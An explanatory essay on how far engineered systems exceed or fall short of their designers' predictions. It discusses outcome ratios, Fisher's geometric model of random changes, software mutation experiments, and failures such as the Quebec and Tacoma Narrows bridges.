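# Do Engineered Systems Exceed or Fall Short of Their Designers' Expectations?

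## What counts as exceeding or falling short

Before they build a system, engineers predict such things as how much a bridge will carry, how long a pump will run, or what a tunnel will cost. The finished system differs somewhat from these predictions, and sometimes differs a lot. One argument is that the differences are mostly for the worse, because a working design depends on many things being right at once, and an unplanned feature is more likely to upset one of them than to improve the whole. Yet some machines do outlast or outperform their makers' forecasts, and it is not obvious how rare they are.

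Anyone counting cases first has to decide what to compare the outcome with. People use "expectation" for at least five different figures, and one machine can beat some while missing others.

### Five yardsticks under one name

Suppose engineers rate a bridge at 40 tonnes and calculate that it will fail at 90. Years later, a test crew loads it until it breaks at 70. The bridge carried 75 per cent more than its rating, but the engineers would still be worried, because it broke 20 tonnes below their prediction, which means something was wrong with the steel, the joints or their arithmetic.

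The 40 tonnes is a calculated safe capacity. *§ 650.305 Definitions*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), describes a load rating as the analysis that determines how much traffic a bridge can safely carry. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Definition of Load Ratings* gives two such figures. The inventory rating is the load that can safely use the bridge indefinitely. The operating rating is the maximum permissible load, and unlimited traffic at that level will shorten the bridge's life. One bridge can therefore have two official capacities, both below its predicted failure load. The difference between a rating and the predicted failure load is margin, the capacity that engineers deliberately provide beyond the calculated requirement.

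The 90 tonnes is the central prediction, the designers' best single estimate, which they think is about as likely to prove too high as too low. This is the figure to compare results with when judging whether a system disappointed its designers, but it is often the hardest one to find in writing. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* describes something close to it, "technical performance measures", where engineers track a quantity such as weight or power against the value they expected at each date.

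A requirement is different again. It is the level a system must reach before the customer accepts it, and NASA's engineers write it as a "shall" statement. Sensible designers aim to clear it with room to spare, so clearing it is the normal case. (Confusingly, NASA uses "stakeholder expectation" for needs and wants that nobody has yet turned into a "shall" statement. That is a wish, and has nothing to do with forecasting.)

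A system can also be judged against the figures its promoters promised to get the project approved. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that in big projects watched by top management, the bias in such figures is mainly political bias, which it calls strategic misrepresentation, while in small projects honest over-optimism is the more likely source. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes the two by intent, describing optimism bias as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate. If promoters deliberately misstated the figures, a system can fall far short of the promise and still do exactly what its designers privately expected.

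The stated design life often isn't a forecast, though it looks most like one. US power reactors get an initial licence of 40 years. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor License Renewal Overview*, that term came from economic and antitrust considerations, not from limits of the technology. Another NRC page explains that Congress picked 40 years because customers had typically paid off a power plant through their bills by then. A reactor still running at 60 has outlasted that repayment period, but it is harder to say whether it has outlasted a forecast, because engineers may have designed some structures and components around the 40-year figure once it existed.

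Confusing these standards can hide a serious fault. On a space shuttle flight before the loss of Challenger in 1986, hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the designers had expected no erosion at all. He compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The design has failed even though the bridge still stands, and engineers should not count the remaining two thirds of the beam as a safety margin. The seal met the requirement, because the shuttle came back, but it did not perform as the designers had predicted.

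### The outcome ratio

A compact way to state a result is the outcome ratio, the achieved value divided by the predicted value on one measure:

*r* = achieved ÷ predicted

For the invented bridge, *r* is 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78. Dividing 70 by the rating of 40 would give 1.75, but that is a different quantity, because the rating was not a prediction.

A ratio above 1 means more than predicted, and whether more is better depends on what the thing is for. It is good if a pump runs twice as long as its makers predicted, but bad if a tunnel costs twice as much as predicted, though the ratio is the same. For some quantities, a miss in either direction is bad. If a fuse's maker predicts that it will melt at 20 amps and it holds until 40, *r* is 2 and the house may burn down. An explosion with twice the predicted yield may kill the people running the test.

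We need to specify whether higher or lower is better for each measure before interpreting its ratio, *r*. Radical outperformance means an outcome at least twice as good as the central prediction on a measure the designers cared about. For the pump's lifetime, that is an *r* of 2 or more, and for the tunnel's cost, it is an *r* of one half or less.

Whether a system appears to have met its reliability forecast can depend on whether we compare failure rates or success rates. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of failure was about 1,000 times management's figure. The chance of success was 0.99 ÷ 0.99999, or about 0.99, times management's figure, which makes the forecast look nearly perfect. Both calculations are correct, but the failure rate is more informative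 because making a machine more reliable means reducing that rate.

### Bias and scatter

Suppose three workshops each predict the lifetimes of five pumps, and then run the pumps until they die. All the figures are invented.

| Workshop | Outcome ratios of its five pumps | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40, 0.70, 1.00, 1.30, 1.60 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 2.30 | 0.60 |

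Workshop A has a bias and little scatter. Its pumps always fall short by about a fifth, so a customer can correct the forecasts by multiplying them by 0.8. Workshop B has no bias but a lot of scatter, so no multiplier will help. Workshop C has both. Four of its five pumps fall short, the typical one badly, yet it made the only radical outperformer in the table. Because a workshop's pumps can usually fall short and still occasionally far exceed expectations, evidence of one pattern doesn't rule out the other.

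Real records can have a modest bias and a lot of scatter. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 40 percentage points and a range from 40.3 per cent under budget to 164 per cent over. Thirty-two per cent of the projects came in between 0 and 20 per cent below their estimates. Raising every estimate by 16.5 per cent would have removed the average bias but left most of the error. The largest overrun was on the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands; without it, the average drops only to 14.6 per cent.

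The ordinary average of several ratios can make performance look better than it was. An *r* of 2 and an *r* of one half are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but they average 1.25, which looks like outperformance. Similarly, workshop C's average of 0.9 looks good only because of one pump. The median is safer, and so is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios), which is exactly 1 for 2 and one half.

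### Performance, cost and time trade off

A system has many outcome ratios, one for each thing that people care about. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) of the RAND Corporation sorted them into cost, performance, time of availability and utility, meaning how useful the system turns out to be. They counted reliability as part of performance, but it helps to keep the two separate, since a machine can be very fast and still be broken most of the time. Side effects are a sixth measure, because they can affect people who never ordered the system.

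The shuttle's main engine shows how far the measures can diverge. It had a greater ratio of thrust to weight than any engine before it. Its designers also aimed for a life of 55 missions, and Feynman found that crews had to replace one of its high-pressure turbopumps every five or six missions and another every three or four, at most a tenth of the specification. (Neither comparison uses a central prediction, strictly speaking. The first is with older engines and the second is with a design aim.)

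Designers can also trade performance, cost and time against one another. A team can gain thrust by testing for two more years, or finish sooner by accepting less thrust. Marshall and Meckling conclude that a prediction about any one means little unless the forecaster fixes the other two. They sharply criticize the phrase "technically feasible". If it means that engineers could reach the performance at some price and on some date, almost every proposal qualifies. If it means at an interesting price and on an interesting date, nobody can refute the claim until someone specifies both.

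So a system can hit its performance target because its builders overspent and ran late, which is roughly what Marshall and Meckling found in American weapons programmes. Anyone who looked only at performance would think the forecasters had done well. Cost estimators usually defend themselves by saying that the design changed, so they had costed a different product. Marshall and Meckling reject this defence because the people who choose between projects treat the estimate as the price of getting the expected performance by a given date, and the estimate should be judged on that basis.

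A system can lose its usefulness even when everything else about it goes to plan. The United States was developing air-breathing intercontinental missiles when the hydrogen warhead made ballistic missiles far more attractive. Accurately forecasting the air-breathing missiles' range would not have kept them useful.

### Whose prediction, and when

People within one programme may hold very different expectations. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a shuttle mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engines that caused one mission in 300 to fail would have met Marshall's expectation, fallen far short of Rocketdyne's and exceeded the consultant's.

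Outsiders can also forecast without studying the design. The range safety officer based an estimate for the shuttle's solid-fuel rockets on previous rocket flights, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman preferred the officer's estimate to management's. Past cases similar enough to use in this way are called a reference class. Choosing the class also takes judgement. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the record included the early flights on which engineers find and fix design errors.

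A trend line reflects the designers' expectations even less. Suppose a team predicts that its new battery will store 300 units of energy per kilogram, an analyst who extends the curve of past batteries predicts 250, and the battery stores 280. It exceeds the trend but falls short of the team's prediction. Headlines about technology "exceeding expectations" are very often based on trends or the views of outside commentators, which don't show how far off the designers were.

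The date of the prediction also matters, because estimates generally improve as the work goes on. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) records a dispute over two Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. The managers wanted to measure overruns from a later budget that included design changes approved by politicians, while the book uses the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The later budget is fairer to the managers, who had not ordered those changes, but the earlier estimate is better for judging foresight because the later budget already includes some of the surprises.

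### Unanticipated features

An unanticipated feature is a property or interaction of the built system that was absent from the designers' model of it. It differs from a component failure, such as a bolt snapping because of a flaw in the steel, which the designers knew could happen and probably allowed for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, by contrast, collapsed because of an interaction between wind and structure that its designers had not expected. NASA defines failure as the inability of a system or part to perform its required function within specified limits. Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, finds that a large part of the profession shares one traditional definition of failure, though engineers also use the word more widely.

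Walsh, Dong and Tumer (2019), in *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design*, define an unintended consequence as behaviour that nobody deliberately designed into a system and that occurs even while the system is running normally. They distinguish this from ordinary failures such as the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which safety mechanisms that should have worked did not. The internal combustion engine, by contrast, warms the climate even when every part is working properly. Its designers knew that it gave off carbon dioxide but missed the interaction with the atmosphere.

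An unintended effect may still be anticipated. A drug company may foresee a side effect that it does not want. Aircraft designers who choose a T-shaped tail know that it brings a risk of a dangerous stall, and they allow for it. Walsh and colleagues count such foreseen effects as unintended consequences, whether designers manage or ignore them, but they are not unanticipated features. An unanticipated feature may stay hidden until something breaks, as at Tacoma Narrows.

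A shortfall does not always come from a feature the designers failed to anticipate. A pump may wear out early because its designers modeled a familiar kind of friction but underestimated it, which is a forecasting error. A system can also contain an interaction that nobody foresaw and still perform as predicted, because the interaction doesn't affect anything that anyone measures. A design's response to the unplanned is therefore a separate question from its forecasters' bias, and an outcome ratio alone is not enough to determine either.

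An unanticipated feature doesn't have to be harmful under the definition. Walsh and colleagues list eleven unintended consequences from the literature, nine of which struck people as bad and two as good. They chose the examples to illustrate the range, so these counts don't show how often unintended consequences are bad. The two good examples are also fairly distant from engineering: the chocolate chip cookie, whose inventor had assumed that the chips would melt into the dough, and the wildlife that flourished in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

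## The argument that unanticipated features make systems worse

The wildlife of the Korean demilitarised zone is one example of a good unplanned effect, but it doesn't show how often unplanned effects are good. According to the asymmetry argument, a feature nobody planned is more likely to degrade a system than to improve it. The argument is based on what a working design is, rather than on a count of cases.

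Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, made a version of this argument on the podcast Bankless. He said it wouldn't be surprising if people building their first rocket were wrong about something, but it would be if the mistake "causes the rocket to go twice as high, on half the fuel" and makes it easier to steer. He was comparing the rocket to AI, and *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, an essay responding to the interview, rejects the comparison.

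He is surely right about rockets, but partly because his example is so extreme. A rocket that went twice as high on half the fuel would greatly outperform its design on two measures at once. Somebody could agree that this almost never happens by mistake and still think that small lucky surprises are about as common as small unlucky ones. The asymmetry argument goes further, because it includes the claim that small surprises also tend to be harmful.

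That doesn't mean that a machine full of surprises will fail. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, counted the first orbital launch attempt of each family of rockets and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. A brand-new rocket presumably contains plenty that its designers did not foresee, and slightly more than half of these reached orbit anyway. (Reaching orbit is a requirement, so the count doesn't tell us how many of the 25 flew better than their designers predicted.)

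### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Of all the ways to arrange a system's parts, only a few serve its purpose.
2. The designers have already exploited the helpful effects they knew of.
3. Nobody selected an unanticipated feature for serving the purpose.
4. So an unanticipated feature is more likely to harm the system than to help it.

Someone who bolted a water pump's shaft, seals, bearings and casing together at random would almost never get a machine that moves water. A working pump is therefore an unusual arrangement of its parts, and most large changes to it would leave a pump that doesn't work. Designers know that a smooth inlet increases the flow, so they make the inlet smooth and include the gain in their prediction. They may not know that the shaft will vibrate at a certain speed. The vibration comes from the shaft's mass and stiffness,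 and nobody put it there to help move water, so it would help only by luck.

The premise that designers exploit the helpful effects they know of supports the argument less than it seems to, because designers also remove the harmful effects they know of. If they have used every helpful effect they know of and removed every harmful one, the unknown effects could still be evenly balanced. The premise does give the argument some support, because exploiting known effects moves the design closer to the best it could be and so leaves less room for it to improve than to get worse. How much this matters depends on how close the design is to that best, and a first attempt may be far from it.

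The argument concerns features of the system as built. Engineers may well often find clever ways round problems that looked fatal, but that is a different matter. The conclusion is only that more unanticipated features harm than help. If 60 per cent do nothing, 30 per cent harm and 10 per cent help, the conclusion is true even though most of the features are harmless.

### Fisher's geometric model

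In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a model that makes the argument precise. He was studying what kind of mutation could improve an organism, but the model's geometry applies equally well to machines.

We can describe a design by *n* numbers, such as its weight, stiffness and running temperature, and treat each number as a position along its own axis in space. Every possible design is then a point, and one point is the best. The actual design is at a distance *z* from the best point, and any closer point is an improvement. An unanticipated feature moves the design a distance *s* in a random direction. The argument depends on how likely this move is to bring the design closer to the best point.

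Split the move into the part that points straight at the best point, called *a*, and the rest, which goes sideways. Sideways movement always increases the distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new squared distance is

*z*² − 2*za* + *s*²

so the move is an improvement only if *a* is greater than *s*²/2*z*. A move that goes neither towards the best point nor away from it makes the design slightly worse, and a helpful move has to make up for that first.

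The average of *a* is zero, because moves towards the best point and away from it are equally likely. But a random move spreads over all *n* directions, so the part along any single line is typically only about *s*/√*n*. With 100 dimensions, that is a tenth of the move's length. When *n* is large, *a* closely follows a bell curve with *s*/√*n* as its standard deviation. Dividing the threshold by that standard deviation shows how lucky a move has to be, and gives

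chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(*s*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

If *z* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the design's distance from the best point. To improve the design, the change must move it at least 0.005 along the line towards that point. With 4 dimensions, the typical movement along that line is 0.05, ten times the threshold, and the chance of improvement is about 46 per cent. With 100 dimensions, the typical movement is 0.01 and the chance is 31 per cent. With 900 dimensions, the typical movement is 0.0033, which is less than the threshold, and the chance is 7 per cent.

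The table adds a smaller and a larger change, still with *z* = 1.

| Size of change, *s* | 4 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 900 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

Very small changes are close to a coin toss even in a complex design, while large changes to a complex design almost never help. (The bell curve is only approximate when *n* is small. With 4 dimensions, the exact figure for a change of 0.1 is about 47 per cent.)

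Real systems have many unanticipated features at once. Twenty-five independent changes of 0.1 mostly point in different directions, so together they typically amount to one change of about 0.5. With 100 dimensions, each change alone has a 31 per cent chance of improving the design, but all twenty-five together have only about a 0.6 per cent chance.

The model also suggests why a rocket that accidentally flies twice as high would be surprising. Halving the distance to the best point can serve as a rough stand-in for a very large improvement, though it isn't the same as doubling performance. A random change of the ideal size halves the distance about 3 per cent of the time with 4 dimensions, but the chance falls far below one in a billion with 100.

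### What the model assumes

Fisher's model has a single best point, and performance depends only on the distance from it. A real machine may have several good configurations, and a large change to a mediocre design could bring it close to another of them. The model also assumes that every change makes the design better or worse, however slightly, whereas many changes to a real machine make no detectable difference.

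All the dimensions matter equally in the model too. If only 90 of the 900 affected the purpose, and the rest were things like the colour of the casing, most of the random change would be in dimensions that don't matter, and the chance of improvement would rise from 7 to 44 per cent.

It isn't clear how to count the dimensions of a real system. A pump has a dozen or several thousand, depending on who describes it, so we can't look up its *n* and calculate its chance of benefiting from an unanticipated change. The model does establish that a change that is random with respect to the system's purpose has a less than even chance of helping, and that this chance falls as the design becomes more complex, as it gets closer to its best point, and as the change gets larger.

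### Random changes to software

Researchers can easily make random changes to software to see what happens, whereas nobody would remove random beams from a hundred bridges. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) did this with 22 working programs. Fourteen were off-the-shelf programs such as the search tool grep, four were benchmarks with unusually thorough tests, and four were simple sorting programs. Together they had over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests.

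The researchers made at least 200 copies of each program for each of three kinds of mutation, with one mutation per copy. The mutations deleted a random piece of code, copied a random piece to another place, or swapped two pieces. The researchers did this to the source code that people write and, separately, to the assembly code, the list of processor instructions that a compiler makes from it. Then they ran each program's own tests on all its mutants.

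On average, 36.8 per cent of the mutants passed every test. The share was never below 21.2 per cent, and it reached 90.4 per cent for the assembly code of one program. To avoid inflating these figures, the researchers mutated only code that the tests run, since mutants with changes in code that never runs would pass automatically. They also counted source-code mutants that compiled to the same instructions as one mutant.

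Schulte and colleagues conclude that software doesn't deserve its reputation for brittleness. Their finding that more than a third of random changes did no detectable damage partly supports this. But nearly two thirds broke something, and passing the tests doesn't prove that the others were harmless. A test suite checks whether the program gives the right answers in the cases its writers thought of, so a mutant that goes wrong in some other case will pass. Mutants that run more slowly will also pass, and those that run faster won't score any higher for the improvement.

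Weak tests account for some of the 36.8 per cent. The off-the-shelf programs came with tests that run less than 40 per cent of their code on average, and 43.7 per cent of their mutants passed. The average was 29.8 per cent for the benchmarks and 26.7 per cent for the sorting programs, whose tests run every instruction. Even 26.7 per cent is a lot of harmless mutations, so poor testing doesn't explain the whole effect.

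An undemanding test can miss much of the damage that mutations do. About 27 per cent of the source-code mutants of one sorting program, a bubble sort, passed the proper tests. When the researchers replaced those tests with one that only required the program to compile and run without crashing, 84.8 per cent passed. So more than half of the mutants ran without crashing but failed the proper tests.

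Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 source-code mutants of the bubble sort that had passed the proper tests. All 35 were correct sorting programs. Twelve printed different spacing, and ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't affect the result. Six did extra or redundant computation and one had lost an optimization, so those seven were probably a little slower than the original. A few of the others may have been a little faster because they dropped an unnecessary step. None sorted better than the original, which already sorted correctly.

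To look for mutations that fix bugs, the researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs. They generated 5,000 mutants of each program that passed the existing tests, then ran new tests that exposed the bugs. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one mutant had repaired a bug by chance.

The count of mutants is less encouraging. Only 207 of the 55,000, or about 1 in 270, repaired anything. All 55,000 had already passed the ordinary tests, as a little over a third of source-code mutants of these programs do. So roughly 1 random mutation in 700 fixed a bug, while nearly two in three broke something that had worked.

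Odds of several hundred to one are much worse than anything in the table above except the bottom right corner. They probably exaggerate the asymmetry, because the only improvement the new tests could detect was the repair of a planted bug, while the ordinary tests could detect many kinds of damage. The percentages also depend on the choice of mutations, and Schulte and colleagues concede that a competent programmer could devise kinds of mutation that would be harmless almost as often or as rarely as desired. Still, it would take a great many undetected improvements to make up the difference.

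### Mutations in animals

Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 per cent of mutations in *Drosophila* fruit flies are effectively neutral, compared with about 30 per cent in hominids (humans and the great apes). Both figures exclude mutations that change nothing at all. They are fairly close to the figures for well-tested software, although the researchers warn against reading much into the comparison.

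A mutation is "effectively neutral" when its effect is too small for natural selection to act on reliably, which depends on the population as well as the mutation. The flies have an effective population of about a million and the hominids about 10,000. Luck plays a larger role in the smaller population, so the same slightly harmful mutation can count as harmful in flies and neutral in hominids. Similarly, whether a 1 per cent slowdown in a program counts as harmful or neutral depends on whether its tests measure speed.

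Mutations that have spread through the whole species are much more likely to be beneficial. In fruit flies, about half of them provided an advantage, because natural selection had already removed most of the harmful ones. Engineers do something similar when they test a prototype, fix what hurts and keep what helps. A mature product may therefore have many beneficial features that nobody anticipated, even if most of the unanticipated features that arose during its development were harmful. The asymmetry argument therefore applies best to a system on its first run.

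### Working designs have working neighbours

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges attacks arguments that count possibilities. In these arguments, there are so many possible arrangements, and so few good ones, that nobody could reach a good one. Creationists use this reasoning against evolution when they compare the origin of a protein to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Gyges objects that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For example, the proteins the eye uses to detect red and green are about 96 per cent alike. The green one would be very hard to make from scratch, but it is fairly easy to make from the red one.

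Gyges draws a similar lesson from the No Free Lunch theorems in computer science, which prove that any two methods of searching for a good solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Some methods still work very well on the problems people want to solve, because those problems resemble one another more than a random sample of all possible problems would. A method that works on one therefore often works on another.

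This is a good objection to the premise that only a few arrangements serve the purpose, if the premise is about all possible arrangements. We can't learn what happens when a pump's shaft vibrates by counting the arrangements of its parts that don't work, because the vibrating pump is still almost the same pump. Schulte and colleagues found that many small changes can accumulate in a program without breaking it. They took a working insertion sort of under 200 assembly instructions and added one mutation after another, discarding every mutant that failed its tests. They ended up with working programs 250 mutations away from the original.

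But the asymmetry argument needs only the more modest premise that, among the designs close to a working one, more are worse than better. Gyges's objection does not refute this premise. Evolution can get from a red-detecting protein to a green-detecting one because selection discards the bad mutations along the way, but nobody has discarded the bad features of a machine that has never run. The walk of 250 mutations also depended on testing at every step. A single random mutation to that program had a 26 per cent chance of passing the tests. If that chance stayed the same at each step, five untested mutations in a row would leave the program working about once in 840 tries.

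The number of neighbours that work also depends on how people build the system. In *Evolutionary Mechanics*, Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) call engineered systems "notoriously fragile" when something unexpected happens. They contrast engineers' habit of giving each part a single, well-defined job with the arrangement in organisms, which have many parts that differ in structure but partly overlap in function. Biologists call this degeneracy. When one part fails, a different one can often cover for it. An identical spare gives less protection, because whatever disabled the original may disable the spare too.

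Whitacre and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a fleet of vehicles whose planners didn't know its future tasks. Fleets whose vehicles had overlapping capabilities coped much better with unpredicted changes and were no less efficient. But Whitacre and colleagues assert the general claim about fragility at the outset, and it fits poorly with the software results. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that designers can make a system less vulnerable to surprises by giving its parts overlapping jobs. According to Whitacre and colleagues, ordinary engineering practice routinely eliminates the conditions that lead to such overlap.

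### Designs with room to improve

The premise that designers have exploited the helpful effects they knew of is weakest for new technology, because they know of few such effects. In Fisher's model, a new design has a large *z*, meaning it is far from its best point. If the design with 900 dimensions were ten times as far from its best point, a change of size 0.1 would have a 44 per cent chance of helping, up from 7 per cent.

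The experiment with planted bugs supports the same conclusion. When Schulte and colleagues planted ten more bugs in one of their programs, the number that random mutations repaired was strongly correlated with the number planted (0.95). The more bugs a program has, the more ways a random mutation can improve it. In 88 per cent of the repairs, the mutation was more than five lines away from the bug and changed some other part of the program so that the bug no longer had any effect.

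Even so, in Fisher's model a random move is at least as likely to take a design further from its best point as closer to it, however far away it starts. An accidental improvement can be very unlikely even when there is room for one. Light bulb makers took decades to arrive at tungsten filaments, so a better bulb was possible all that time, but it would still have been astonishing if Edison had happened to use tungsten without giving the filament any thought. In a study by Schulte and colleagues, no mutation ever repaired a planted bug in which the program called the wrong function, because that would have meant finding the right function elsewhere in the program with exactly the right inputs.

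A design can also be far from optimal and close to disaster. Early rockets were inefficient by later standards, so they had a lot of room to improve, but a small leak could destroy one. Fisher's model doesn't account for this because performance in it changes smoothly with distance from the optimum, without sudden drops.

### Unplanned features are not random draws

Surprises in real systems follow the laws of physics. A bridge identical to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have twisted in the same wind. If people build fifty bridges to the same design, the effects of truly random changes would partly cancel out, but overlooked physics would affect all fifty in the same direction.

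A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't require unanticipated features to be literally random, only to arise for reasons unconnected with the system's purpose. The laws of aerodynamics are the same whether or not a bridge has to carry cars, so there is no reason to expect an overlooked aerodynamic effect to help the bridge carry them.

The reply is correct, but it requires "unconnected" to be almost exactly true. In the earlier design with 900 dimensions, a random change of 0.1 has a 7 per cent chance of helping. If the changes lean slightly towards the best point, so that on average a tenth of their length points that way, the chance rises to 93 per cent. With half that lean, the chance is 50 per cent. If the changes instead lean away from the best point by a twentieth of their length, the chance falls to about 1 in 700.

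So in a complex design, the answer depends almost entirely on whether unplanned features have some slight connection with the purpose. Complexity makes purely random features very harmful, but it also makes even a weak tendency to help or harm decisive. In a building, for example, stiff parts take up load whether or not the engineer counted on them, and this usually helps it stand. Friction, corrosion and metal fatigue mostly do harm, although engineers have long known about them and usually allow for them. We can't work out from geometry which tendency wins in bridges or rockets, so we have to look at how actual bridges and rockets have performed.

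### How often and how much

The argument's conclusion is about how often unanticipated features do harm, not how much harm they do. Suppose nine in ten unanticipated features reduce a system's performance by 1 per cent and the tenth raises it by 20 per cent. Harmful features are then nine times as common as helpful ones, but the average effect is a gain of 1.1 per cent.

In Fisher's model, random changes make performance worse on average if performance falls in proportion to the squared distance from the best point, which is a fair approximation near the top of any smooth peak. Moves towards the best point and away from it cancel out on average, so a change of size *s* adds an average of exactly *s*² to the squared distance, regardless of the number of dimensions. With 4 dimensions, a change of size 0.1 helps almost half the time, but the average result is still a loss.

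The loss is small, though. With *z* = 1, a change of 0.1 increases the squared distance by 1 per cent on average. The worst such change increases it by 21 per cent and the best reduces it by 19 per cent. In the case with 900 dimensions, 93 per cent of surprises do harm, but the typical harm is barely noticeable. The average loss grows with the square of the change, so a surprise five times as large causes 25 times the average loss.

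Gyges otherwise rejects counting arguments but makes a concession that fits this pattern. Gyges argues that incremental research goes very wrong only if the researchers have badly misjudged how large a step they took or how well they understood what they already had. In Fisher's model, a rocket builder who misjudges the drag by 1 per cent is taking a small step, while one who has misunderstood how rockets work is taking a very large one and has almost no chance of a pleasant surprise.

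Modelling performance as a smooth peak understates the harm from unanticipated features when a system has a point of no return, as a bridge does. It can also understate their benefit, because people sometimes come to value a thing for something other than its original purpose. The Korean demilitarised zone exists to keep two armies apart, and judging it only by that purpose ignores the value of its wildlife.

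How much harm matters also depends on whether the harmful versions can be discarded. Schulte and colleagues could delete hundreds of broken mutants with almost no effort and keep the one that repaired a bug, so they could accept odds of several hundred to one against a repair. An engineer who builds a single bridge has no other versions to choose from.

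## Large failures and what the designers had not foreseen

When a bridge collapses, the government often appoints an inquiry that can read the designers' calculations and question the designers under oath. The reports from these inquiries are some of the best evidence of what designers leave out of their models. This section covers five well-documented failures over more than a century: two bridges, a nuclear reactor, a rocket and a power grid. In most of them, the feature that caused the failure had been present in earlier systems without causing harm.

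### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

Most of the load on a very large bridge is its own weight, which engineers call the dead load. Engineers badly misjudged the dead load of the Quebec Bridge, a steel railway bridge that was to cross the St Lawrence River with a main span of 1,800 feet. Mr Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company designed it, and the consulting engineer Theodore Cooper approved his work. In April 1904, Szlapka predicted that the bridge would weigh at most 5 per cent more than estimated.

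Designers have to guess a bridge's weight before they can size its parts, but the weight depends on the parts. They therefore size the parts, add up their weights, and repeat the calculation until the guessed and calculated weights agree. According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), nobody repeated the calculation for the Quebec Bridge. By early 1905, the drawings of the anchor arm, which reaches back from the main pier towards the shore, were complete enough to give its weight to within about 2 per cent. Cooper discovered the error a year later from a report on materials, when six panels of the arm were already standing. He estimated that the stresses would be 7 to 10 per cent higher than planned, judged this safe, and let the work go on.

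The designers also misjudged the strength of the lower chords, the long members along the bottom of the arm, which are squeezed lengthwise by the bridge's weight. Each chord consisted of several steel ribs tied together by latticing, a set of lighter diagonal bars. The specification allowed higher stresses than past practice had established, and nobody ran the special tests that the commissioners thought such a bridge needed.

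As the builders extended the bridge over the river, the compression in these chords grew. Engineers Ireland notes that one of them, A9L, was visibly bowed in the days before the collapse. On 29 August 1907 it buckled under less than its intended working load. The matching chord, A9R, followed immediately, and 75 workers died, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*.

The commissioners blamed the design of the chords and concluded that the extra weight had hastened the collapse. They added that the error in the weight would have condemned the finished bridge even if the chords had been strong enough.

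Skipping the recalculation had done no harm on earlier bridges. The Royal Commission explained that experience with ordinary spans let designers estimate the weight so accurately that they did not always need to check it. Nobody had the experience to estimate the weight of a bridge like this one that accurately.

The designers got the dead load wrong, but they knew their bridge had weight, so this was a forecasting error rather than an unanticipated feature. The chords are a better example of an unanticipated feature, because the designers were counting on the ribs to act together as one column and the latticing was too weak to make them do so.

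### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep. Federal officials thought his estimate of $11 million was excessive and urged the state to consult Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges. Griggs (2022) relates that Moisseiff believed he could make the truss shallower without making the bridge less stiff. The final design had solid girders only 8 feet deep. According to American Heritage, the old rule of thumb limited a span to 150 times the depth of its stiffening. Moisseiff's main span of 2,800 feet was 350 times the depth of its girders.

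The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge predicted that it would withstand the wind, and it would have if the wind had only pushed steadily against it. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of the federal board of inquiry, which found the bridge safe against all the static forces that engineers usually considered. The designers' model left out how a flexible deck's movement changes the forces on it.

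The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell in the wind even during construction. On the morning of 7 November 1940, with the wind at about 40 miles per hour, a clamp that tied the deck to the north cable slipped. The up-and-down motion turned into twisting, and the roadway tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other. As WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* explains, the twisting deck changed the flow of air around it, so that the air pushed it further in the direction it was already going. Engineers call this torsional flutter. The vertical cables holding up the deck began to snap, and most of the main span fell into the water.

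(Many physics books instead used the bridge as an example of resonance, in which the wind happens to push at the structure's natural frequency. Later authors have rejected that explanation, as Physics Today reports, although engineers still argue about the details.)

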